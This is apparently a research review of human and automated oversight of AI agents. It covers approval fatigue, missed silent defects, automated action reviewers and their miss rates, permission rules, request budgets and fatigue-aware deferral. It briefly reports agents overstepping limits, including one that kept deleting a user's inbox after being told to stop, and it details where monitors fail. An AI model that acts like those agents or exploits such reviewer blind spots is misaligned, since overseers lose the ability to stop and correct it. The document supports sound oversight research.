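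Several differences could explain the gap. Unwanted actions made up 39% of Yan's simulated day, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and people miss more when targets are rare. Yan's participants also had little time for habituation over 18 prompts, and they had practised beforehand by judging examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. An operator therefore cannot assume that either experiment's catch rate will apply to the actual job and has to measure it there.

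### Faults in work that looks finished

Anyone who reads the prompt carefully can see a clearly dangerous command, but many side effects are harder to recognise, like the archived price list that looks out of date. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly failed the supplied checks in another, and contained a silent defect in the third, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

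Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), so an operator cannot find poor reviews by asking overseers how confident they are. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time went to repairing the code.

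Participants missed most of the defects despite checking the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond running the supplied checks, but often it could not have exposed the defect. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent in general terms to check its own work would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants stopped at general checks in 23 tasks. In 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. Overseers evidently need an idea of what might be wrong as well as a willingness to check.

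Participants seemed to check more carefully just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure prompts closer scrutiny and a single success can restore trust. But only six people had a correct task in between, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest.

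The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed about 39% of these defects. If the gap arose only because extra care wore off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level, but it fell to 9%. Either a success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start, or part of the gap is due to chance.

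Performance improved over the session as a whole, whereas fatigue alone would have made it worse. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant had expected to pass all three, failed one, and began to suspect "a trap in the questions."

Participants were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31% in the first. Practice may account for some of the gain, but it also fits Mackworth's finding that observers kept their accuracy better when someone told them how they were doing. Participants' confidence barely changed after they saw the results. Six tasks are too few to test habituation, which may take dozens of similar prompts to develop.

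### Approving more with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The paper also counts interruptions per turn, where a turn is the agent's work from a user message to its next pause. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

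Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A more sceptical reading is that experienced users have grown tired of approval prompts and now notice only some of the problems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same data, notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

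People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm. Interruptions therefore show that people are steering the agent, and perhaps watching it, but not that they would catch a dangerous action.

Other explanations don't involve vigilance. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval comes from people changing the setting to suit themselves. Experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged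 about five a day.

People lose little by giving up approvals if they were stopping only about one dangerous command in seven, as in the later experiment. But an interruption can come too late if the harm is immediate. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her real inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and carried on when she told it to stop.

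*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. They were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. If experienced users had found a better strategy, developers who gave agents more freedom might have been expected to use such safeguards more.

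Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more actions without close review. The survey recorded what people said at one point in time, so it cannot show whether their reviewing habits had changed.

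Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring." Another described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

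But many of the same people also chose which requests to check closely. When an agent asked to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, 76.6% looked more carefully. Almost half said they read permission requests carefully, though people in Dissanayake's experiment were confident even when they missed problems, which is a reason to doubt such self-assessments. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline.

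All of these studies either compare different people or rely on memory. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, instead followed 400 programmers over seven months, through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, with about 1.0 per review in their earliest reviews and 0.8 in their latest.

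In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everybody. They were treating agents' code differently, either because they had stopped looking closely or because the code had improved.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers comment less when they find less wrong. The agents' developers updated them during the study, so the code may have improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

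The study found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and that it depended more on this number than on the date. This counts against a general improvement in the agents as the explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of the reviewers had done no more than 17 reviews, so the effects of experience and date are difficult to separate. The study also cannot show how much of the rise consists of mistaken approvals.

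### Staying motivated for three months

Programmers who supervise an agent usually want the code it writes, but a paid reviewer may get nothing from the agent's work and so may depend more on feeling that the reviews matter. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each tutor's job included reviewing at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and writing feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

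By the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors were calling the task boring, tiring and tedious. They could manage the workload, but they were more troubled by the repetitive conversations and by not being able to see whether their feedback had any effect. One tutor described the work as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons." However, five conversations a week is a light load, and an overseer who received 400 requests a day might well find workload the bigger problem.

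The tutors had good reason to doubt their influence. Their feedback changed nothing for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. In week 9, the researchers turned the most common complaints into new instructions for the assistant, telling it mainly to keep its explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints. They also added features to the review screen that let tutors filter conversations, discuss them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback.

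After these changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, and the eighth gave the same rating as before. Mastery covers how well they understood the task and could see the effect of their work. Tutors also had a clearer sense of purpose, which they described as improving the assistant for future students. They expected the repetition to be easier to bear if their feedback affected the assistant more. The new instructions and features were introduced together, so the study cannot show which of them helped.

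Tutors particularly liked the filter because it let them pick conversations that interested them. Operators should be careful with such a feature, because if overseers all avoid the same dull cases, faults in those cases can go unnoticed.

Tutors still complained that the task was repetitive and doubted that their feedback mattered, since it had changed the assistant only once. One asked whether the reviews would be "valued and considered." They also lacked an agreed standard for good behaviour. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and judged it the opposite way in another. Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to decide what the assistant should do, which a better screen cannot settle. An agent that learned from this feedback would have received contradictory lessons even though the tutors were paying attention.

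The study had only eight tutors and about three weeks on the new screen, so it is better at identifying problems than at measuring remedies. It recorded how the tutors felt about the work but did not test whether bored tutors missed more faults. It suggests that operators should often show overseers what their feedback changed. This should be easier with an agent like Cursor's, which can have a new version ready within hours, than with an assistant that changed once in a semester.

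### Losing the skill to judge

An attentive and motivated overseer still has to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the percentages are rough, but the results suggest that practice in using agents does not make up for a lack of skill in the task itself.

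Supervising an agent may gradually erode the skill needed to do it well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." It builds on a paradox the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared to step in when the machine fails. The paper adds that the decline could reinforce itself. Overseers with weaker judgement approve more readily, developers train the agent on those approvals, and the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

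One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users only have to judge the documents a search engine returns, but they have to foresee the consequences of an agent's actions. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. Their reply explains why supervising an agent is harder than searching, but it does not show that overseers lose skill.

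Direct evidence for such a loss is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite people's reports of declining skills and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. One person Dissanayake's team interviewed said that "my coding skills are getting rusty" from letting AI generate everything. None of this evidence compares the same overseers' skills before and after months of supervising an agent.

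The file-tidying employee could lose track of who uses which documents, since people learn this partly by handling them. After the agent had done all the tidying for a year, the employee might no longer know that the sales team opens the old price list every Monday, and so might approve archiving it even after reading the request carefully. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Tidying one folder by hand each week would keep some of the employee's knowledge fresh and give the agent a demonstration to learn from.

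## Deciding which actions need a person

For each kind of action, an operator can prevent it, let it run and log it, send it to an automated reviewer, or ask a person. Only asking a person uses the overseer's attention every time, and the overseer pays less attention as requests repeat. Asking therefore makes sense only where a person's answer is likely to achieve more than the other options would.

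### Sorting the actions

Whether an action needs a person depends on whether someone can undo it, how much harm it could do, and whether judging it takes knowledge that only the user has.

An action that is easy to undo can usually run without approval if the log is good enough for someone to find and reverse a mistake. Operators can often make an action reversible by changing it slightly. If the file-tidying agent moves unwanted files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, someone may need only a few minutes to find a file it moved by mistake. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with an option to undo the action later. A learning agent should not treat an expired countdown as approval, because the user may never have seen it. However, some harm is immediate, and nobody can recall a file the agent has already sent to a customer.

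The size of the harm matters because every request has a cost. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, c the catch rate, H the cost of the harm in minutes and t the minutes it takes to answer. Asking saves time on average when

p × c × H > t

Asking the file-tidying employee, who catches 80% of harmful actions, is worthwhile only if the harm would outweigh the two hours of reading worked out earlier. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the harm would have to outweigh more than twelve hours of reading, as a lost contract might. The formula leaves out the value of what the agent learns from each answer.

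Some actions are right for one user and wrong for another. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service, and too loose for someone who never wants the agent to share them.

For the file-tidying agent, an operator might sort the actions like this:

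| Action | Can someone undo it? | Likely harm | Private knowledge needed? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a file | Yes | Minutes of searching | Rarely | Run and log |
| Deleting a file permanently | No | Lost work | Often | Prevent, and use a holding folder |
| Sending a file outside the company | No | Leaked information | Sometimes | Prevent |
| Merging two documents | Yes, if the agent keeps the originals | Wrong figures in use | Sometimes | Automated reviewer |
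| Archiving a file that colleagues still open | Yes | A team works without it | Yes | Ask a person |

### How automated review works in coding agents

Several companies that make coding agents have replaced most permission prompts with automated review. Claude Code now uses automated review by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without review, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project without review, because version-control software lets the user see and reverse the edits. Most other actions, including operating-system commands and changes to files elsewhere, go to a language model for review.

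The reviewer first makes a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. It then re-examines the blocked actions, reasoning step by step, and allows most of the harmless ones. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion and switching off logs, and require it to check whether the user authorised the action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so these do not affect its decision.

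A block rarely stops the work, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar limit for the company's coding agent, Codex, which stops its current work after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits bring in a person when something may have gone wrong, so the requests that follow should be harmful more often than ordinary prompts are. Anthropic designed Claude Code's reviewer never to approve a few actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to run the command personally or leave the automatic mode.

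Automated review greatly reduces the number of requests that reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, which limits what the agent can affect. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and asked the user about the other three. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer at Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of conversations include an interruption.

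The file-tidying agent performs 10,000 actions in five weeks, so at OpenAI's rate the employee would receive three requests over that period. But if 0.5% of those actions were harmful, there would be about 50 harmful actions, and a reviewer that denied only seven actions would let at least 43 harmful ones through. Three requests in five weeks is a good result only if the agent rarely causes harm or the sandbox contains most of it.

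### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated reviewer judged the same dangerous commands as the testers. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate stayed level through the session while the testers' rate fell. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table follow from these.

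| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have blocked the action in 943 cases, so adding the person raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers' low catch rate is only part of the reason. They caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six. The commands the model missed apparently tended to look harmless to people too.

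Adding a second automated reviewer can also prevent few errors while blocking many permitted actions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,215 access requests for which formal rules determined the right answer. The best model approved one forbidden request and denied ten permitted ones. Requiring a second model to agree prevented the one wrong approval, but the second model vetoed 171 permitted requests. A high number of blocks can also be misleading. In one of the study's setups, a smaller model gave no usable answer in about three quarters of cases, and the system blocked all of those actions without judging them.

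Real mistakes are harder to spot than the commands in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A reviewer could likewise treat "Tidy the sales folder" as permission to archive the price list.

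The reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. At those error rates, it would block between three and four of the file-tidying agent's 400 daily actions. If the operator passed every block to the employee, about half of the requests would concern real harm, compared with 4% under the filter described earlier, so the employee would trust them far more. But the error rates come from coding, and the reviewer would do worse on harms it has no way to recognise.

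The reviewer did less well in an independent test. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran an agent on 682 coding tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, such as lost data or a leaked password. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval and in 14.8% under Claude Code's automatic mode. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different software around the agent, and an OpenAI model did the reviewing instead of Anthropic's own.

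The researchers' alternative runs each command in a sandbox first, shows the reviewer what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. This reduced harm to 6.7% of tasks. It helps because the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the project's settings, and nobody can tell which from the command alone. The extra caution also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without restrictions to 48.6%.

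Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and may have used them for different work.

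### What only the user knows

The overlap between testers and reviewer is weak evidence about side effects that depend on private preferences. Anthropic's testers judged commands that would be dangerous for almost anyone, in a test environment that was not their own, so they had no private knowledge to apply. An automated reviewer with no information about the sales team's Monday routine would approve archiving the price list, while an employee who knew the routine might not. For side effects like this, the cases that only a person catches could make up most of the total instead of six in 943.

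Models can judge well whether an action is permitted when someone has written the permission down. Jing and colleagues also tested eight reviewers on 160 cases in which the same action, such as a refund, was allowed or forbidden depending on the evidence supplied, for example whether a manager's authorisation was still in force. Two of the eight judged every case correctly. The price list is harder because nobody has recorded what the sales team wants.

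A model can partly fill this gap by learning from a user's past answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what personal data an assistant could share in imagined situations. Their model predicted these decisions with 66.9% accuracy without the person's earlier answers and 85.1% overall with them. It was still wrong about one decision in seven, and a model that learns from careless answers will reproduce the carelessness.

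Some knowledge that seems private leaves a record. A log of who opens each file would show the Monday visits to the price list, and a reviewer that could read the log might stop the agent from archiving the list. Cursor's reviewer can already open files in the user's project before it decides. Operators should give the reviewer such records where they can and ask people only about what no record shows, such as whether the sales team still wants the list. If the employee doesn't know, that question should go to the sales team.

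People also seem more willing to object when asked about what they want. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission prompts. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but users can also judge them against their own goals instead of having to assess whether a technical command is safe.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users can decide beforehand what the agent may do instead of answering each request. Yan tested this in the simulated day of 18 actions described earlier and preregistered the main analyses. Of the 113 participants, 34 decided whether to approve or reject each action. For another 44, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The remaining 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending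 or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those who worked with the model. The adjusted gap between rule-writing and approving each action was 20 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8 to 32. The gap between rule-writing and working with the model was smaller and was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but writing them took time, and the total time was not reliably shorter.

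Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while people who had to approve every action let through only 40% of the same seven actions. Part of this difference could arise because the strictest participants chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But that cannot explain why the participants who set rules blocked less overall, since the total includes everything that "never" stopped. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions and no requested ones, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

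An action that nobody requested may still be welcome. All 31 rule-writers who received a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm a flight approved the call. Excluding that call, approval rates were 61% for rule-writers and 32% for people who approved each action, so it does not explain the difference either. A more serious limit is that participants spent about eleven minutes on an imaginary day, with none of their own money or data at risk. The four categories were also broad, and three of them mixed requested and unrequested actions. Narrower rules might have settled more decisions. Yan proposes that a system could detect repeated approvals, such as those for messages to the same recipient, and suggest a rule covering only that recipient. The user would need to consider the suggestion carefully, because repeated approvals may reflect habit.

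The model in this experiment referred every unrequested action to the user, but users approved 46% of them. Referring doubtful actions to a person can therefore let through many that the reviewer caught. One safeguard is to keep the action blocked unless the user deliberately overrides the reviewer. In Codex, an override covers one retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied, and the reviewer can still deny the retry.

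### Broad "always allow" rules

People who receive too many prompts may write rules to avoid them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of people who use Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. It reported that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad. Many of those rules allow every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run any program written in the Python programming language. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

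Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI and attribute them to frustration with constant approvals. The figures don't show people's reasons, and some users may work on disposable machines where a broad rule does little harm. But Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, and they chose "allow" only 10 times out of 140. We would expect this difference if prompts drive people towards permissive rules, but the comparison is loose because the people and tasks were different.

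A broad permission rule ends approval requests for dangerous actions as well as harmless ones, and a learning agent then gets no feedback on anything the rule covers. Claude Code therefore ignores very broad rules in automatic mode and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that formats code. OpenAI advises operators who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox to cover those specific actions. The employee who keeps approving moves between two project folders could safely get a rule for those two folders, but "always allow archiving" would also let the agent archive the price list.

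### The dispute over approving each action

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that approving an agent's actions one by one fails as a safeguard. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compares overseers to nurses who answer every alarm on their first day but fewer after weeks of false alarms. Amazon instead relies on fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. In The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, Brandwine adds that people are inconsistent too, but we are more used to how they fail. Deoras, of Amazon's cloud business, told Fortune (2026) that agents should try their actions in a sandbox to avoid overwhelming consumers. Gomes and McPeak likewise argue that asking too often creates a safety problem.

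Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn against concluding that people are dispensable. They observed a biology laboratory where an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent measured one fly and used the result for the whole group. The answer fell within the accepted range by chance, so researchers found the error only when they examined how the agent had reached it. A reviewer that looks for dangerous commands would have found nothing to block. Passi and Singh also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers may lose the skill to judge the work.

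Both sides accept that nobody can usefully review every action. Passi and Singh want fewer, deliberately placed points where people have enough information to inspect and redirect the agent well. They disagree with Amazon more sharply about responsibility. Brandwine holds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for an outage it causes, even if they did not approve each step. Passi and Singh fear that such an arrangement turns users into "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

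The tester experiment supports Brandwine where the danger is obvious and the same for everyone. But it lasted a single session, so it cannot show how months without routine approvals affect people's judgement, and the evidence that overseers lose skill is still limited. Amazon itself still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added senior-engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes after it lost orders in an incident that involved an agent's advice from an outdated internal wiki. This is consistent with Brandwine's view, because an experienced engineer who examines a whole change has far more information than a user who answers a prompt about one command. An operator who removes routine approvals could use some of the time saved for such reviews, which would also keep the overseer familiar with the work.

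## Setting a budget for requests

The overseer's attention limits how many requests are useful, even after the operator has decided which actions may need a person. If the file-tidying agent asked about all 400 of its daily actions, the employee might catch only 5% of the harmful ones, roughly the rate that Anthropic's testers fell to after 50 or more prompts. With two harmful actions a day, the employee would stop an average of 0.1 a day, or one every two working weeks. Suppose instead that the agent asked only about the 20 riskiest actions, which included 1.6 of the two harmful ones on average, and the employee caught half of those. The employee would then stop 0.8 harmful actions a day, eight times as many, while answering a twentieth of the requests.

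The comparison depends less on the 50% catch rate than on how well the agent can rank its actions by risk, which is a task for the next stage. The shorter list stops more harms at any catch rate above 0.1 ÷ 1.6, or 6.25%. But twenty actions picked at random would include only 0.1 harmful ones on average, and the employee would stop 0.05 harms a day, fewer than if they answered all 400 requests badly.

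### Finding the best number

To compare limits, an operator needs to estimate how many harmful actions the requests would include and what share of them the overseer would catch. As the limit rises, the requests include more harmful actions, but the overseer catches a smaller share of them. Each increase also adds fewer harmful actions than the last, because the riskiest actions are already included.

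The table uses invented figures. Each missed harm takes up 600 minutes of people's work. Each request takes one minute to answer, rather than the 30 seconds assumed earlier, because risky actions need more thought.

| Requests a day | Harmful actions among them | Catch rate | Harms stopped a day | Minutes saved, less answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 53% | 0.64 | 372 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 50% | 0.80 | 460 |
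| 42 | 1.8 | 45% | 0.81 | 444 |
| 100 | 1.95 | 33% | 0.64 | 286 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 5% | 0.10 | −340 |

The best of these limits is 20. A limit of 42, about the number of requests the earlier filter sends, would prevent slightly more harm, but the employee would spend 22 more minutes answering requests to prevent harm equivalent to six minutes. The higher limit would be worthwhile if each harm were equivalent to more than 2,200 minutes.

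Nobody has published a curve like this for people who oversee agents, and the experiments by Yan and Anthropic used tasks too different for their results to be plotted on one. An operator therefore has to try several limits and measure the catch rate under each.

### Deciding on a single request

The earlier rule for when to ask a person compared the expected saving with the time it takes to answer. A budget adds a second cost, λ, which is the harm that the request does to later answers. The agent should ask when

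p × h × L > c + λ

As before, p is the chance of harm, but h is now the catch rate, L is the loss avoided and c is the answering time. L, c and λ are all in minutes. If h is 0.5, L is 600, c is 1 and λ is 2, the agent should ask when p exceeds (1 + 2) ÷ (0.5 × 600), or 1%.

Without λ, the threshold would be 0.33%, and the average file-tidying action would qualify for a request because it has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. An agent that ignored λ could justify each request individually and still send far too many. With λ included, the rule gives the same answer as the table. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 adds ten requests that concern harmful actions 4% of the time, which is above the threshold, while raising it from 20 to 42 adds 22 that do so only 0.9% of the time, which is below it.

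A request can be worthwhile even if p is below 1% when one answer would settle many later cases, as with a kind of action the agent has never tried.

### Why the cost to later answers is hard to measure

λ is the hardest term to measure because its effect is small and spread over many other requests. In the example, the employee sees 1.6 harmful actions a day, and each one missed costs 600 minutes. A λ of 2 minutes therefore means that one extra request a day lowers the catch rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Twenty extra requests would lower it from 50% to about 46%. To detect that difference reliably, an operator would need the employee's answers to about 2,400 harmful actions under each limit. At 1.6 a day, collecting them would take about six years per limit.

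Comparing extreme limits is more practical. If the catch rate kept falling at the same pace up to 100 requests a day, it would drop by 16 points, and about 145 harmful actions under each limit would be enough to detect the drop. Seeded tests could supply that many within months. But the operator would have to assume that each added request lowers the catch rate by as much at 20 requests a day as at 100, which may be wrong.

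Ordinary records are poor evidence of how requests affect the catch rate, because the agent usually does different work on days with many requests, and that difference could lower the catch rate by itself. Some requests may also improve later answers. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more hidden defects just after a visible failure, so a request that reveals a real problem might make λ negative for a while.

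### Planning around a person who tires

Research on learning to defer studies a similar choice. For each case, a system either gives its own answer or defers to a person. In the basic version, it defers when the person is more likely to be right. Most methods assume that the person's accuracy never changes, even over a long shift.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called FALCON that does not make this assumption. FALCON keeps a workload counter that starts each session at zero, rises by one when the person handles a case, and stays the same when the AI handles one.

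A fatigue curve converts the count, n, into the person's expected accuracy. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

- During warm-up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n₁)²
- After warm-up: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − n₂)))

Here n₁ is the count at which accuracy peaks, n₂ is the count at which it falls fastest, and k controls how steep the fall is. In Zhang and colleagues' first example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and can fall to 70%, with k at 0.1. For a session of 100 cases, n₁ is 5 and n₂ is 37.5. After 20 decisions, accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ (1 + e^−1.75), or about 0.96. After 60 decisions, it is 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ (1 + e^2.25), or about 0.73. An AI with a constant accuracy of 80% would be the better choice from the 45th decision on.

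This curve also shows why a single value of λ may be too simple. The same request can lower the person's accuracy more than four times as much later in a session. The tenth decision lowers it by about 0.16 percentage points, while the 38th lowers it by about 0.75.

FALCON uses the current case and the counter to choose whether the person or the AI answers. It earns a point for every correct answer in the session, whoever gives it. Because each deferral makes the person less accurate on later cases, the best choice depends on what may come later. Zhang's team therefore trained the system by trial and error over many simulated sessions, so it could learn to save the person's attention for cases where it would help most.

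The operator also sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases that go to the person. During training, a penalty for deferring grows while the person's share is above the upper limit, and a second penalty grows while it is below the lower limit. In one setting, limits of 55% and 65% left about 40% of cases to the AI. The first penalty acts like λ in the asking rule, because it counts against each request. But it only enforces the limit the operator chose, and is not evidence that the limit is right.

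### How well FALCON works

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. FALCON's accuracy, averaged over every division of the work from all human to all AI, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. On the everyday objects, they also trained and tested every method under specific patterns of fatigue. FALCON's lead was 0.8 points when the person barely tired, 3.8 under normal fatigue and 5.0 under rapid fatigue, as one would expect if the gain came from planning around fatigue.

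These tests used a simulated person rather than real people. It gave the right answer with the probability set by the curve, and otherwise a random wrong one. It never recovered within a session but started each new session fresh. The tests therefore cannot show how to use short breaks, although Mackworth's observers regained much of their accuracy after one.

Zhang's team made one comparison with real behaviour, using an older study in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. FALCON still did best when the simulated person followed that decline. But the team took only the shape of the decline from the radiologists, and the simulated person was classifying colon tissue.

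FALCON would need two further changes before an operator could use it to oversee an agent. Its counter treats every case as equally tiring, but the clinicians studied by Ancker and colleagues responded less to repeated reminders and were unaffected by total workload, so the counter would have to account for repetition. The reward would also have to give missed harms more weight, because it is based on overall accuracy, which is a poor measure when harm is rare.

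In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) present a system that learns from past sessions how a person's accuracy usually changes, rather than relying on a fixed fatigue formula. It also considers whether the person got the most recent checked case right. They modelled three people whose accuracy changed as they labelled small images, then replayed 200 real answers from each. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with a standard method that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

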